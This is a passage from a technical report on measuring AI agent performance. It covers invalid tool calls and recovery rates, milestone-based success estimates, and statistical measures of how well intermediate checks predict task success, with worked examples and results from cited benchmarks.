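| Survival curve at depth *k* | Share of all runs that make at least *k* calls, with the first *k* all valid | Missing from the curve at every depth |
| Full-trajectory executability, *q* | Share of runs with no invalid call | Lowers *q* |
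| Recovery rate, *r* | Share of runs with an invalid call that still succeed | Raises *r* |

These measures accept any sequence of calls that runs, so they don't penalise an agent for leaving a reference path. The survival curve also falls when runs finish early, so a drop doesn't always mean an error. With GPT-5.4 on one benchmark, 94% of one agent's runs had no invalid call, but its survival curve had fallen to 82% by the fourth call. At least 12% of its runs must therefore have finished without an error in fewer than four calls (own calculation).

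### Clean runs and recovered runs

Call a run clean if it has no invalid call. Every successful run is either clean or a recovery, so the overall success rate is the sum of two parts:

P(success) = P(clean and successful) + P(not clean and successful)

A share *q* of runs are clean. If *s* is the success rate of clean runs, the first part is *qs*. The other 1 − *q* of runs succeed at the recovery rate, so the second part is (1 − *q*)*r*. Therefore:

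P(success) = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*

In the invented set of 100 rebooking runs, 80 passed the schema check and 20 failed it. Of the runs that passed, 45% succeeded, compared with 20% of those that failed, so the base rate is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.40. The second premise holds when *r*, the success rate after a failed check, is close to zero. If *r* is as high as *s*, the success rate after a passed check, an invalid call doesn't help predict the outcome.

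Rezaeian and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick in four agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Prompt Planning writes a plan first but does not enforce it, while a plan-conditioned agent receives its plan as an explicit guide. In Dual-Loop, an LLM checks the plan-conditioned agent's plan before the agent acts.

Each of the 12 combinations attempted 564 tasks once, making 6,768 runs. Two hundred tasks came from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests sequences of function calls. Another 200 came from ToolSandbox, where the agent serves a simulated user and its calls change a stored state. The remaining 164 were the airline and retail tasks of τ³-Bench. These are some of the results, with *s* as an own calculation from the published rates and counts:

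| Benchmark and model | Agent | Clean runs, *q* | Success if clean, *s* | Success after an invalid call, *r* | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, GPT-5.4 | ReAct | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| | Plan-conditioned | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| BFCL, Llama-4 | ReAct | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| | Plan-conditioned | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 | ReAct | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
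| | Plan-conditioned | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Llama-4's plan-conditioned agent made at least one invalid call in 190 of its 200 runs on BFCL. It succeeded in 138 of those runs and in all ten of the others, so 93% of its successes followed an invalid call. Learning that a run contained an invalid call lowers its estimated chance of success only from 74% to about 73% (own calculation), because almost every run contained one.

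With GPT-5.4 on BFCL, all 61 ReAct runs that contained an invalid call failed (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate was 6%). The plan-conditioned agent made an invalid call in more runs, 106, but 88% of those runs succeeded. How well this check predicted failure therefore depended on the agent's design, even with the same model.

The experiment doesn't show why, but the two agents may have made different kinds of mistake. A plan can lead an agent to use an identifier before looking it up, as in the contact example, and the rejected call does no damage. ReAct's invalid calls may more often have meant that the agent had lost track of the task.

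On ToolSandbox, the plan-conditioned GPT-5.4 agent succeeded slightly more often after an invalid call (73%) than without one (about 65%). With roughly 100 runs in each group, the difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that mistakes helped, but the check gave no useful warning of failure. Similarly, GPT-4.1 with ReAct on τ³-Bench succeeded in 14 of its 26 runs with an invalid call (54%), compared with about 45% of runs without one. On the same tasks, Llama-4 with ReAct succeeded less often after an invalid call (11%) than without one (about 24%). The success rates for runs without an invalid call are this report's own calculations.

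### What happens when fewer calls fail

If invalid calls caused most failures, preventing them should raise the success rate. Dual-Loop provides a rough test of this because it differs from the plan-conditioned agent only in checking and revising the plan. For each planned step, the LLM checks that the tool exists, that the arguments fit, that earlier steps provide any information the step needs, and that its preconditions hold. If a step fails a check, the planner writes a new version of the plan, with a limit of five plans on BFCL and ToolSandbox. The scorer counts only the calls the agent makes, not the plans.

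| Benchmark and model | Runs with an invalid call: unchecked plan | Checked plan | Success: unchecked plan | Checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, GPT-5.4 | 53% | 6% | 94% | 94% |
| BFCL, GPT-4.1 | 65% | 4% | 93% | 96% |
| BFCL, Llama-4 | 95% | 13% | 74% | 79% |
| ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 | 52% | 7% | 69% | 63% |
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4.1 | 65% | 4% | 62% | 62% |
| τ³-Bench, GPT-5.4 | 7% | 7% | 51% | 46% |
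| τ³-Bench, GPT-4.1 | 21% | 19% | 49% | 45% |
| τ³-Bench, Llama-4 | 40% | 49% | 18% | 14% |

On BFCL and ToolSandbox, checking the plan removed most of the invalid calls but hardly changed the success rate, because most runs with an invalid call succeeded anyway. Dual-Loop did far better than ReAct on BFCL (94% versus 61% with GPT-5.4), but the agent with an unchecked plan did just as well, so the gain came with the plan, not the checking. Reducing invalid calls can still be worthwhile if each one costs money or triggers an action outside the system.

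The recovery rate was also misleading. With GPT-5.4 on BFCL, it fell from 88% to zero when Dual-Loop checked the agent's plan, although overall success stayed the same. Only 12 of Dual-Loop's runs had an invalid call, and these may have been on the hardest tasks. Ranking agents by recovery rate alone would put Dual-Loop last, even though its rate may be low because it avoided the errors that are easy to fix.

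On τ³-Bench, checking the plan didn't even reduce the number of invalid calls. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve because 93% of its runs were already clean, but Llama-4 had plenty of room and still got slightly worse. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan written in advance goes out of date as the customer replies and the records change, though they did not test this.

A follow-up experiment on the same 164 tasks gave GPT-5.4 the same initial plan each time and varied how the plan was checked. None of the settings clearly changed the share of clean runs. The most thorough setting, in which GPT-5.4 checked up to five plans, raised that share by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 3.0). It also used about 41,000 more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took almost three minutes longer per task. When GPT-4.1 checked the plan, success fell by 8.5 points,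 although the interval runs from 0.6 to 16.5. Success also fell by 7.3 points when the agent was told that its plan had passed without any model checking it. Approval may have made the agent too reluctant to depart from the plan, but there could be other explanations.

### Getting past an error

Other benchmarks also show that agents usually recover from individual errors. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Its 300 tasks include cleaning sales data and updating a code repository. The researchers labelled errors in a sample of 6,864 runs. Agents recovered from 89.8% of tool errors in the general-task part of that sample. Of 1,400 runs that earned full credit, 403 (29%) contained at least one error.

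An agent can recover from a tool error in this sense and still fail the task. Qwen3.8-27B often tried to call a file-reading tool that the Goose harness did not provide. Other models in Goose read the same kind of file through the command line. In a task about recovering a certificate, Qwen eventually read the file it needed and queried the database, but it never wrote a plan and did not produce six of the required outputs. Qwen averaged 25.9 points out of 100 in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode, which has the file-reading tool. The missing tool explains only part of that gap, because the invalid calls occurred on only 33 of the 261 tasks inspected.

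The number of errors predicts failure better in some studies than in others. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 operated ServiceNow, a platform for managing business services, its error rates were about the same in successful and failed tasks. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), by contrast, most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors, and the relationship was strongest for GPT-5. Task difficulty may explain part of that relationship, since a hard task can produce both more errors and more failures.

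Errors are a stronger sign that an agent will fail when they make up most of its actions. *MultiAgentBench* (2025) attributes the very low task score of Llama-3.1-70B to its function calls, fewer than half of which were executable. The share was about 80% for two other Llama models and almost 100% for two GPT models. An agent that loses half its steps to errors has fewer left for the task, even if it responds well to each error.

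Continued activity after an error is poor evidence that an agent is recovering. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools and sorted the failed runs by what the agent did after an error. In 48.6% of them, the agent kept making many tool calls without recovering, and in 26.7% it stopped early or gave an invalid answer.

### Leaving the path and coming back

An agent can also go wrong without making an invalid call, by opening the wrong screen or repeating steps that achieve nothing. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents GraceBench, which measures these errors in agents that operate phone apps through the screen. For each of ten apps, the researchers mapped the screens and the actions that lead from one to another. They then marked the part of the map that makes progress on each task, including alternative routes. An automatic evaluator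 compares video of each step with the map. A deviation is a step that leaves the marked part, and a loop is a series of repeated steps without progress.

Eleven models attempted 169 tasks twice, once with a short statement of the goal and once with step-by-step instructions. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51%) contained a deviation or a loop, so a check that allowed neither would have rejected them.

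Deviations and loops were still much more common in failed runs. With step-by-step instructions, 31% of the steps in an average failed run were deviations, compared with 9% in an average successful one. Across all 3,718 runs, about 16% of those with a loop succeeded, compared with 54% of those without one (own calculation from the published rates). A loop was therefore a useful warning, although failing runs may loop more partly because they go on longer.

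Runs also succeeded more often when the agent returned to the path quickly. Zhang and colleagues matched runs by task, instructions, and the time and progress at which the agent first deviated. When the agent returned within three steps, 26% of runs succeeded, compared with 13% when it did not. But of the 1,301 runs in which the agent returned from every deviation of this kind, only 31% succeeded.

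Models that completed more tasks did not always return to the path more often after deviating from it. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64%, but returned to the path after 56% of its deviations. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a much weaker model built for operating screens, succeeded on 17% of tasks but returned after 82% of its deviations. This comparison understates GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to recover if it deviated mainly on the hardest tasks. The same problem affects Dual-Loop's recovery rate.

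Agents can reach the goal without taking every expected step, and keeping them closer to the expected path did not raise their success rate. Compared with short instructions, step-by-step instructions reduced deviations by about five percentage points and raised the share of expected steps that agents completed by three points. But agents succeeded in 639 of 1,859 runs with step-by-step instructions and 655 of 1,859 with short ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74% of the expected steps with step-by-step instructions and 63% with short ones, and had the same success rate with both.

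### Milestones and the routes they miss

Milestones have the same weakness, which matters most when evaluators use them to estimate a success rate they can't measure directly. Suppose a task has two milestones and an agent passes each 10% of the time, so it completes the task 1% of the time. An evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. They could instead start 100 runs at each milestone, see about ten passes at each, and multiply the two rates. This would reduce the typical error of the estimate from 1.0 to 0.4 percentage points (own calculations).

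Phuong and colleagues proposed this milestone method in 2024 for estimating whether AI agents can perform dangerous tasks. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested it. With *M*₁ to *M*ₙ as the milestones, the estimate is:

P(success) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is the probability that the agent passes a milestone, given that it passed the previous one. Evaluators measure this by starting the agent as if it had already done the earlier work, using either a human-written solution or the state left by a successful run. The formula assumes that the agent can complete the task only by passing every milestone in the given order.

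Højmark and colleagues used ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic and maths questions. They chose tasks in which each step depended on the last, which should suit the method. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo some of the easier ones, with 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs from each milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent also submitted the right answer at every milestone in order, the estimates were good, and only one task's true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval.

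The researchers then graded the same agents' complete runs on the final answer alone, as most evaluators would. Seven of the ten true success rates now fell outside the intervals. The milestone estimates were consistently too low because the formula leaves out every run that reached the right answer without passing the milestones as expected.

Suppose that in 100 runs of the rebooking task, the agent finds the booking 90 times. In 60 of those runs it calls `change_flight`, and in 54 of the 60 it also pays the correct refund. Multiplying the milestone rates gives an estimated success rate of 90/100 × 60/90 × 54/60, or 54%. In another 25 runs the agent cancels and rebooks, and 23 of those end with the right flight and refund, so the true success rate is 54 + 23, or 77%. More runs would make the 54% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 77%.

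The underestimate is likely to grow with task complexity, since a large codebase may have several bugs that an agent can fix in any order. In an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, underestimating is more serious than overestimating because it makes the agent look safer than it is.

### What later work has added

The milestone method resembles subset simulation, an engineering technique for estimating the probability of rare failures. Two later papers apply this family of techniques to rare outputs of language models, not to agent tasks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) scores each sample, uses the observed scores to set a series of rising thresholds, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each threshold to the next. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) builds its intermediate events in a similar way. A sample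 that passes the last threshold must have passed all the earlier ones, so the product accounts for every way of reaching it. Agent tasks rarely come with a score like this, and an agent can succeed without passing a milestone such as "called `change_flight`".

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers what an evaluator can conclude when an agent fails every test at every milestone. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four milestones, and the agent has a 1% chance of passing a milestone on each attempt and can make 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of completing the task is about one in a million. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only four successes in 100 attempts, and its chance is about 1.8% (own calculations).

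The researchers applied their method to a published test by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini models each failed ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts an agent could make before the evidence no longer limited its chance of success to 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If failures erase all progress, the agent could make 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, it could make ten. These figures assume that the agent has no other route to the goal and is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared starting state. The first assumption failed in Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

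### Multiplying average stage rates

Multiplying stage pass rates can give the wrong completion rate even when there is only one route through the task. Suppose an agent passes the average stage 95% of the time and a task has ten stages. Multiplying gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That estimate is correct if every stage of every task has a 95% pass rate, regardless of what happened in earlier stages.

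Now suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a pass rate of 100% at every stage, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 90%. The average stage pass rate is still 95%. The agent completes all the easy tasks and 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the hard ones, so its overall success rate is about 67%. The estimate of 60% is too low because failures cluster in the hard tasks. A run that would fail at three stages counts as only one failed run, so the same number of stage failures causes fewer runs to fail.

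The same thing can happen within a single task if one cause affects several stages. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden factor that determines whether the agent passes every milestone or none. If the factor is favourable in half of runs, each milestone has a 50% pass rate when tested separately. For two milestones, multiplying the pass rates gives 25%, but the agent passes both in 50% of runs.

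Evaluators can avoid this error by measuring each stage only on runs that reached it on their own. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the pass rate measured this way rises from 95% at the first stage to 97% at the tenth, because many runs on hard tasks have failed by then. Multiplying the ten rates gives the actual completion rate of 67% (own calculation). Tests that use prepared starting states lose this information because they place the agent at stage ten of hard tasks, a stage it would seldom have reached on its own.

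Prepared states can also make the estimate too high if they are better than what the agent would have produced. For example, stage rates measured on the developers' own code would not reflect how earlier undetected mistakes harmed the work of Cuadron and Gupta's agents.

Ignoring whether a run reached a stage can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) studied agents on long computer-security tasks, one of which tested whether an agent could reuse a state it had reached earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low success rate on this task, but checkpoints showed that in most of its failures it had never reached the state, so the low rate was weak evidence of how well it could reuse one.

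Multiplying per-step success rates works best when the steps are alike. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs one at a time. The correct move is known at every step, so the researchers could estimate the error rate from a random sample of steps before attempting a full run. The rate also stayed stable as they added disks. Over a million steps, though, the estimate has to be very precise. If a single error ruins the run, an error rate of one in ten million gives a 90% chance of completing it, while a rate of one in a million gives 37% (own calculations).

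## Measures of how well a check predicts success

Evaluators can measure how well a check predicts success in at least six ways, and the same check can look strong on one measure and nearly worthless on another. Some measures describe outcomes after a pass, some describe outcomes after a fail, and others average the two.

### One check, measured several ways

Suppose the airline runs its rebooking agent 1,000 times and checks whether every tool call in a run was executable. These counts are invented:

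| | Run succeeded | Run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 445 | 455 | 900 |
| Failed the check | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Passing the check is weak evidence here that a run will succeed. Of the 900 runs that passed, 445 succeeded, so the positive predictive value is 49%, four percentage points above the base rate of 45%. It could not have exceeded 50%, because 900 runs passed and only 450 runs succeeded in total. Only 5 of the 100 runs that failed the check succeeded, so a fail is strong evidence that a run will not succeed.

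Sensitivity is the share of successful runs that pass the check, here 445 of 450, or 99%. Specificity is the share of failed runs that fail the check, here 95 of 550, or 17%. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) advises doctors to use a highly sensitive test to rule out a disease, because few people with the disease test negative. Similarly, few successful runs fail the rebooking check, so failing it is evidence that a run will not succeed. But high sensitivity alone is not enough. If only 1% of the failed runs had failed the check, failing it would have been about as common among successful runs as among failed ones, and so would not have been evidence of either outcome.

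Likelihood ratios take both rates into account. They work with odds, the number of successes per failure, which start at 450/550, or 0.82:

odds after a pass = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.82 × 1.20 = 0.98

odds after a fail = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.82 × 0.064 = 0.05

A pass multiplies the odds of success by 1.2, while a fail divides them by about 16. Converting the odds back to probabilities gives the same results as before, 49% after a pass and 5% after a fail.

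Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. For two yes-or-no variables, it is:

(445 × 95 − 455 × 5) / √(900 × 100 × 450 × 550) = 0.27

A correlation of 0.27 is close to the maximum of 0.30 that is possible with 900 passes and 450 successes, although many researchers would call it weak. A check that nearly every run passes cannot correlate strongly with an outcome that occurs about half the time. The correlation also does not show that almost all the information comes from the failed checks.

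AUROC compares every successful run with every failed run and counts ties as half. For a pass-or-fail check, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Most pairs tie because both runs passed the check. The check looks even worse when measured by accuracy, because predicting success after every pass and failure after every fail would be right in 540 of the 1,000 runs, while always predicting failure would be right in 550.

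The right measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Measure | Rebooking check |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a run to succeed if it passed? | Positive predictive value | 49% (base rate 45%) |
| How likely is a run to succeed if it failed the check? | Success rate after a fail | 5% |
| What share of successes would be lost by stopping runs that fail? | 1 − sensitivity | 1% |
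| What share of failures would that catch? | Specificity | 17% |
| How much does each result change the odds? | Likelihood ratios | × 1.2 for a pass, × 0.064 for a fail |
| How well does the check rank successes above failures? | AUROC | 0.58 |
| How much grading could the check save? | Squared correlation | 7% |

### How the base rate affects each measure

Predictive values change with the difficulty of the tasks, even if the check treats successes and failures exactly as before. These figures keep the sensitivity and specificity of the invented check and change only the base rate:

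| Base rate | Success after a pass | Success after a fail | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.7% | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 45% | 49% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 91% | 37% | 0.30 | 0.58 |

On the easiest tasks, more than a third of the runs that fail the check succeed anyway. An evaluator who had measured the check on harder tasks and expected 5% of these runs to succeed would discard many good runs.

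Doctors face the same problem when they interpret test results. Habibzadeh gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%. For an 80-year-old man whose prior probability of cancer is 80%, a positive result raises that probability to about 98%. For a 25-year-old whose prior probability is 0.5%, the same result leaves it below 5%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* cites a medical test that resembles the rebooking check, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16% in a sample of 2,162.

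Sensitivity and specificity are more stable than predictive values, but they can change too. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies in which specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity hardly changed. An agent may also fail in different ways on easy and hard tasks, so evaluators should measure both rates again when the tasks change.

### Signal–Validation Alignment

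Xia and colleagues devised their own measure, Signal–Validation Alignment (SVA), for the Tool-Genesis benchmark, where models write tools for another agent to use. For each attempt *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the check's score and *r*ᵢ the rate at which the agent's later trajectories pass validation, both from 0 to 1. If *Z* is the number of attempts with a score of zero, the formula is:

SVA = Σ *s*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / (Σ *s*ᵢ + *Z*)

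Without *Z*, SVA would be an average of the downstream results, weighted toward attempts with high scores. Each zero adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so it lowers SVA.

Schema-F1 compares the model's tool definitions with reference ones. In single-pass mode, its SVA was about 0.01 for Qwen3-8B and 0.19 for Qwen3-235B. With repair, its SVA rose from 0.32 at 8B to 0.51 at 14B. The strict unit tests had an SVA of 0.14 at 235B in single-pass mode, and with repair their SVA rose from 0.26 at 8B to 0.48 at 14B. Xia and colleagues also report an SVA of 0.58 at 235B with repair, but they don't name the check. They conclude that intermediate scores are weak proxies for success without repair, and that the scores align with success substantially better when repair is used.

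They prefer SVA to correlation because it tests whether high scores coincide with good results and penalises a check that often returns zero. The penalty makes some sense for the weakest models. Suppose the one server that Qwen3-8B launched in single-pass mode was the only one that scored above zero and the only one that worked. The correlation between score and success would then be a perfect 1, based on a single working server.

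But SVA does not isolate how well a check predicts success. For a pass-or-fail check, each pass adds one to the sum of scores and each fail adds one to *Z*, so the denominator is the total number of runs. The numerator counts the runs that both passed and succeeded. Therefore (own analysis):

SVA = runs that passed and succeeded / all runs = base rate × sensitivity

The rebooking check has an SVA of 445/1,000, or 0.445. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same while the base rate rose from 10% to 90%, its SVA would rise from 0.10 to 0.89.

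SVA can even favour a check with no relation to success over one that predicts it almost perfectly. These cases are invented:

| | Runs that pass | Runs that succeed | Runs that do both | SVA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check unrelated to success | 90% | 60% | 54% | 0.54 | 0 |
| Check closely related to success | 30% | 27% | 27% | 0.27 | 0.93 |

Runs succeed 60% of the time whether they pass or fail the unrelated check. With the other check, 90% of the runs that pass succeed and none of the other runs do, but its SVA is half that of the unrelated check.

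Within a single set of runs the base rate is fixed, so SVA ranks pass-or-fail checks by sensitivity alone. A check that passed all 1,000 rebooking runs would score 0.45, the same as a check that passed exactly the 450 successful ones. Correct warnings also do not raise SVA. The rebooking check's most useful results are the 95 failed runs it caught, but its SVA would be the same if it had passed all 95.

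Schema-F1 is a graded score, so the formula for pass-or-fail checks does not apply to it exactly, but its SVA still depends on the base rate. If a graded score is never zero and has no relation to success, its SVA equals the average success rate.

The published averages allow a rough test of how much this explains. Suppose that servers that failed to launch scored zero on both Schema-F1 and task success, and that Schema-F1 had no relation to success among the servers that did launch. With *L* as the launch rate, *F* as the average Schema-F1 and *T* as the average task success, SVA would be:

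*F* × (*T* / *L*) / (*F* + 1 − *L*)

These are the results beside the reported values (own calculations):

| Qwen3 model and mode | Reported SVA | SVA if Schema-F1 had no relation to success after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, single pass | about 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 235B, single pass | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 8B, repair | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 14B, repair | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 235B, repair | 0.58 (check not named) | 0.47 |

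Most of the increase appears even when Schema-F1 cannot distinguish launched servers that work from those that don't. The remaining differences may reflect a real relation or a different measure of success. Xia and colleagues' discussion gives success rates for Qwen3-235B (0.193 without repair and 0.622 with it) that differ from those in their table. With the rates from the discussion, the calculation produces 0.19 and 0.62, closer to the reported 0.19 and 0.58.

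In the benchmark's pass-through figures, SVA rose with repair while correlation fell. Because these figures are cumulative, the SVA of a level 1 pass is the share of attempts that reached level 4, which repair raised from 0.09 to 0.30 for Qwen3-235B. The correlation between passing level 1 and reaching level 4 fell from 0.48 to 0.20 for that model, and it also fell at the other three model sizes (own calculations).

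The rise in SVA therefore shows that larger models, and models with repair, produce more servers that both score well and work. It does not show that the scores became better at predicting which servers would work. To test that, evaluators would need to compare the success rates of high-scoring and low-scoring servers separately for each model.

### A graded score in real runs

*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes enough figures to compare several measures on the same runs. It gave agents 21 tasks in single-cell biology, the study of gene activity and other properties of individual cells. Each task supplied raw or nearly raw data and asked for a specific scientific conclusion. A program compared the agent's structured answer with the correct one. Seventeen combinations of a model and its surrounding software completed 1,068 runs, of which 125 (11.7%) succeeded.

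Up to four LLM judges also scored each run with a rubric listing steps the task's designers considered critical, such as choosing the right biological comparison. Successful runs scored 75.9% on average and failed runs 58.7%. The correlation between rubric score and success was 0.29, and the AUROC was 0.77.

A correlation of 0.29 sounds weaker than an AUROC of 0.77, largely because success is rare. Unlike AUROC, correlation depends on the relative sizes of the two groups, successes and failures. Metsämuuronen (2026), in *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d*, illustrates this with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a *d* of 0.52 when the groups are the same size, but 1.18 when one group contains 95% of the cases.

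By the same formula, the correlation of 0.29 in scBench-Long corresponds to a *d* of about 0.94. If half the runs had succeeded, with the same *d*, the correlation would have been about 0.43 (own calculations). A low correlation with a rare outcome can therefore understate how well a score separates successes from failures.

Neither measure shows which scores are most useful. Of the 106 runs in the top tenth of rubric scores, 47 (44%) succeeded, nearly four times the base rate. About 8% of the other runs succeeded. As a pass-or-fail check, scoring in the top tenth has a correlation with success of about 0.34 (own calculations), not far from the 0.27 of the invented rebooking check. But the rebooking check is useful mainly when a run fails it, which is a strong warning, while the top-tenth check is useful mainly when a run passes it. Missing the top tenth lowers the estimated chance of success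 by only about four percentage points.

More than half of the runs in the top tenth still failed. Diks and colleagues found that agents often completed parts of an analysis correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. In one task, agents had to determine whether a single family of signals dominated communication between human and monkey cells in an embryo. The data did not support any single dominant family, but agents often chose the one with the most interactions, and only 2 of 50 runs succeeded. The figures pool all 17 combinations of model and software, so differences between these combinations may also explain some of the overall correlation.

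The judges agreed with one another (average pairwise correlation 0.90) much more closely than their scores tracked success, so a score can be highly repeatable and still predict the outcome poorly. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar contrast for methods that automatically improve agents. Its process metric is the share of an agent's own checks whose output would let the agent notice a failure. Evaluation noise caused 13 to 57 times less variance in this metric than in final success.

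Low noise makes changes in behaviour easier to detect. The share of file edits that agents immediately tested rose by 8.7 percentage points with one method and fell by 18 points with another method and a different model. Neither method detectably changed the success rate. *The Resolution Hypothesis* treats process metrics as diagnostics and advises against using them to choose the better agent, because an agent that passes more checks may not solve more tasks.

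### Combining many signals

A predictor that combines many signals can do much better than a single check. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict the outcome of an agent's run before it finished. The classifiers used hundreds of features of the run so far, such as repeated actions, test results, the time since the last edit and the wording of error messages. Where a benchmark had published solutions, the features also included how closely the agent's work overlapped with those solutions. One classifier looked for signs of success and another for signs of failure, and the run stopped early only when one of them was confident enough.

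The researchers used more than 21,000 trajectories from three benchmarks and tested the classifiers each time on an agent left out of the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, the classifiers stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted the outcome correctly in 95% of those cases. Using the predictions in place of the real outcomes changed the agents' measured success rates by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and the ranking of the 16 agents stayed almost the same.

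The 95% applies only to runs in which a classifier was confident, so it is not comparable with the accuracy of a check that must classify every run. The classifiers could also learn which tasks were hard, because their features included the task text and they were trained on other agents' attempts at the same benchmark. Their accuracy may therefore be lower on new tasks. Even so, the result shows that the steps of a run can contain much more information about its outcome than one check extracts.

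### Using a weak check to save grading

A check that is too weak to replace the outcome grader can still reduce the number of runs that people need to grade. The idea comes from control variates, a standard statistical technique for making estimates less noisy. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) gives the formula for evaluating agents:

adjusted result = *v* − *c*(*w* − *ω*)

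Here *v* is the result of interest, *w* is a related quantity whose true average *ω* is known, and *c* is a constant that sets the size of the correction. If *v* and *w* tend to rise together and *w* came out above its average by chance, *v* is probably too high as well, so the formula lowers it.

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied the technique to human ratings of generated text, with modest gains. On a news summarisation task, 100 human ratings combined with one automatic metric were worth 106 ratings without it, and better metrics or clearer instructions for the raters increased this to about 115.

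Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea when the true average of the check is unknown but evaluators have many ungraded runs from which to estimate it. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a version that, for a pass-or-fail check, amounts to:

estimated success rate = success rate in graded runs + *λ* × (pass rate in ungraded runs − pass rate in graded runs)

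Suppose a person grades 100 rebooking runs, and the airline has check results for another 10,000. Of the graded runs, 48 succeeded and 92 passed the check, but only 90% of the ungraded runs passed. The graded sample contains slightly too many passes, and runs that pass succeed more often, so 48% is probably a little high. When ungraded runs greatly outnumber graded ones, the best value of *λ* is the difference in success rate between runs that pass the check and runs that fail it, which is about 0.44 here. The corrected estimate is 48% + 0.44 × (90% − 92%), or about 47.1%.

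The correction does not require the check to be accurate. If the check has little relation to success, the best *λ* is close to zero and the estimate almost matches the one from graded runs alone. The benefit depends on the squared correlation between check and outcome. Chen and colleagues show that when ungraded runs far outnumber graded ones, the number of graded runs needed for a given precision falls by a fraction roughly equal to that squared correlation.

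A signal with a correlation of 0.29, like the rubric score in scBench-Long, can therefore save at most about 8% of the graded runs, because 0.29² is 0.084. An evaluator who needed 1,000 graded runs would still need about 916. Failing the rebooking check is a strong warning, but only a tenth of runs fail it, so the check would save about 7%. A signal would need a correlation of about 0.71 to halve the number of graded runs (own calculations).

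The 8% limit assumes a linear correction, in which each extra point of the score counts the same. Chen and colleagues note that other corrections may do better with graded scores. In scBench-Long, replacing the score with whether a run reached the top tenth would raise the saving to about 11% (own calculation). For a pass-or-fail check, the linear correction already achieves the best precision possible in large samples.

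In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) rate automatic metrics for machine translation by how much human grading each would save. For each pair of translation systems, they correlate the difference in human scores with the difference in metric scores on the same text. They then average the squared correlations over all pairs. An average of 0.4 means that the metric would reduce the human grading needed by about 40%.

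This rating does not measure agreement, because squaring removes the sign. A metric that consistently gave better translations lower scores could save as much grading as one that gave them higher scores, because the correction estimates the direction of the relationship from the graded sample.

Gao and colleagues also used only the scores from GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the difference between systems. These intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. When the researchers combined GEMBA with human scores, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those based on human scores alone.

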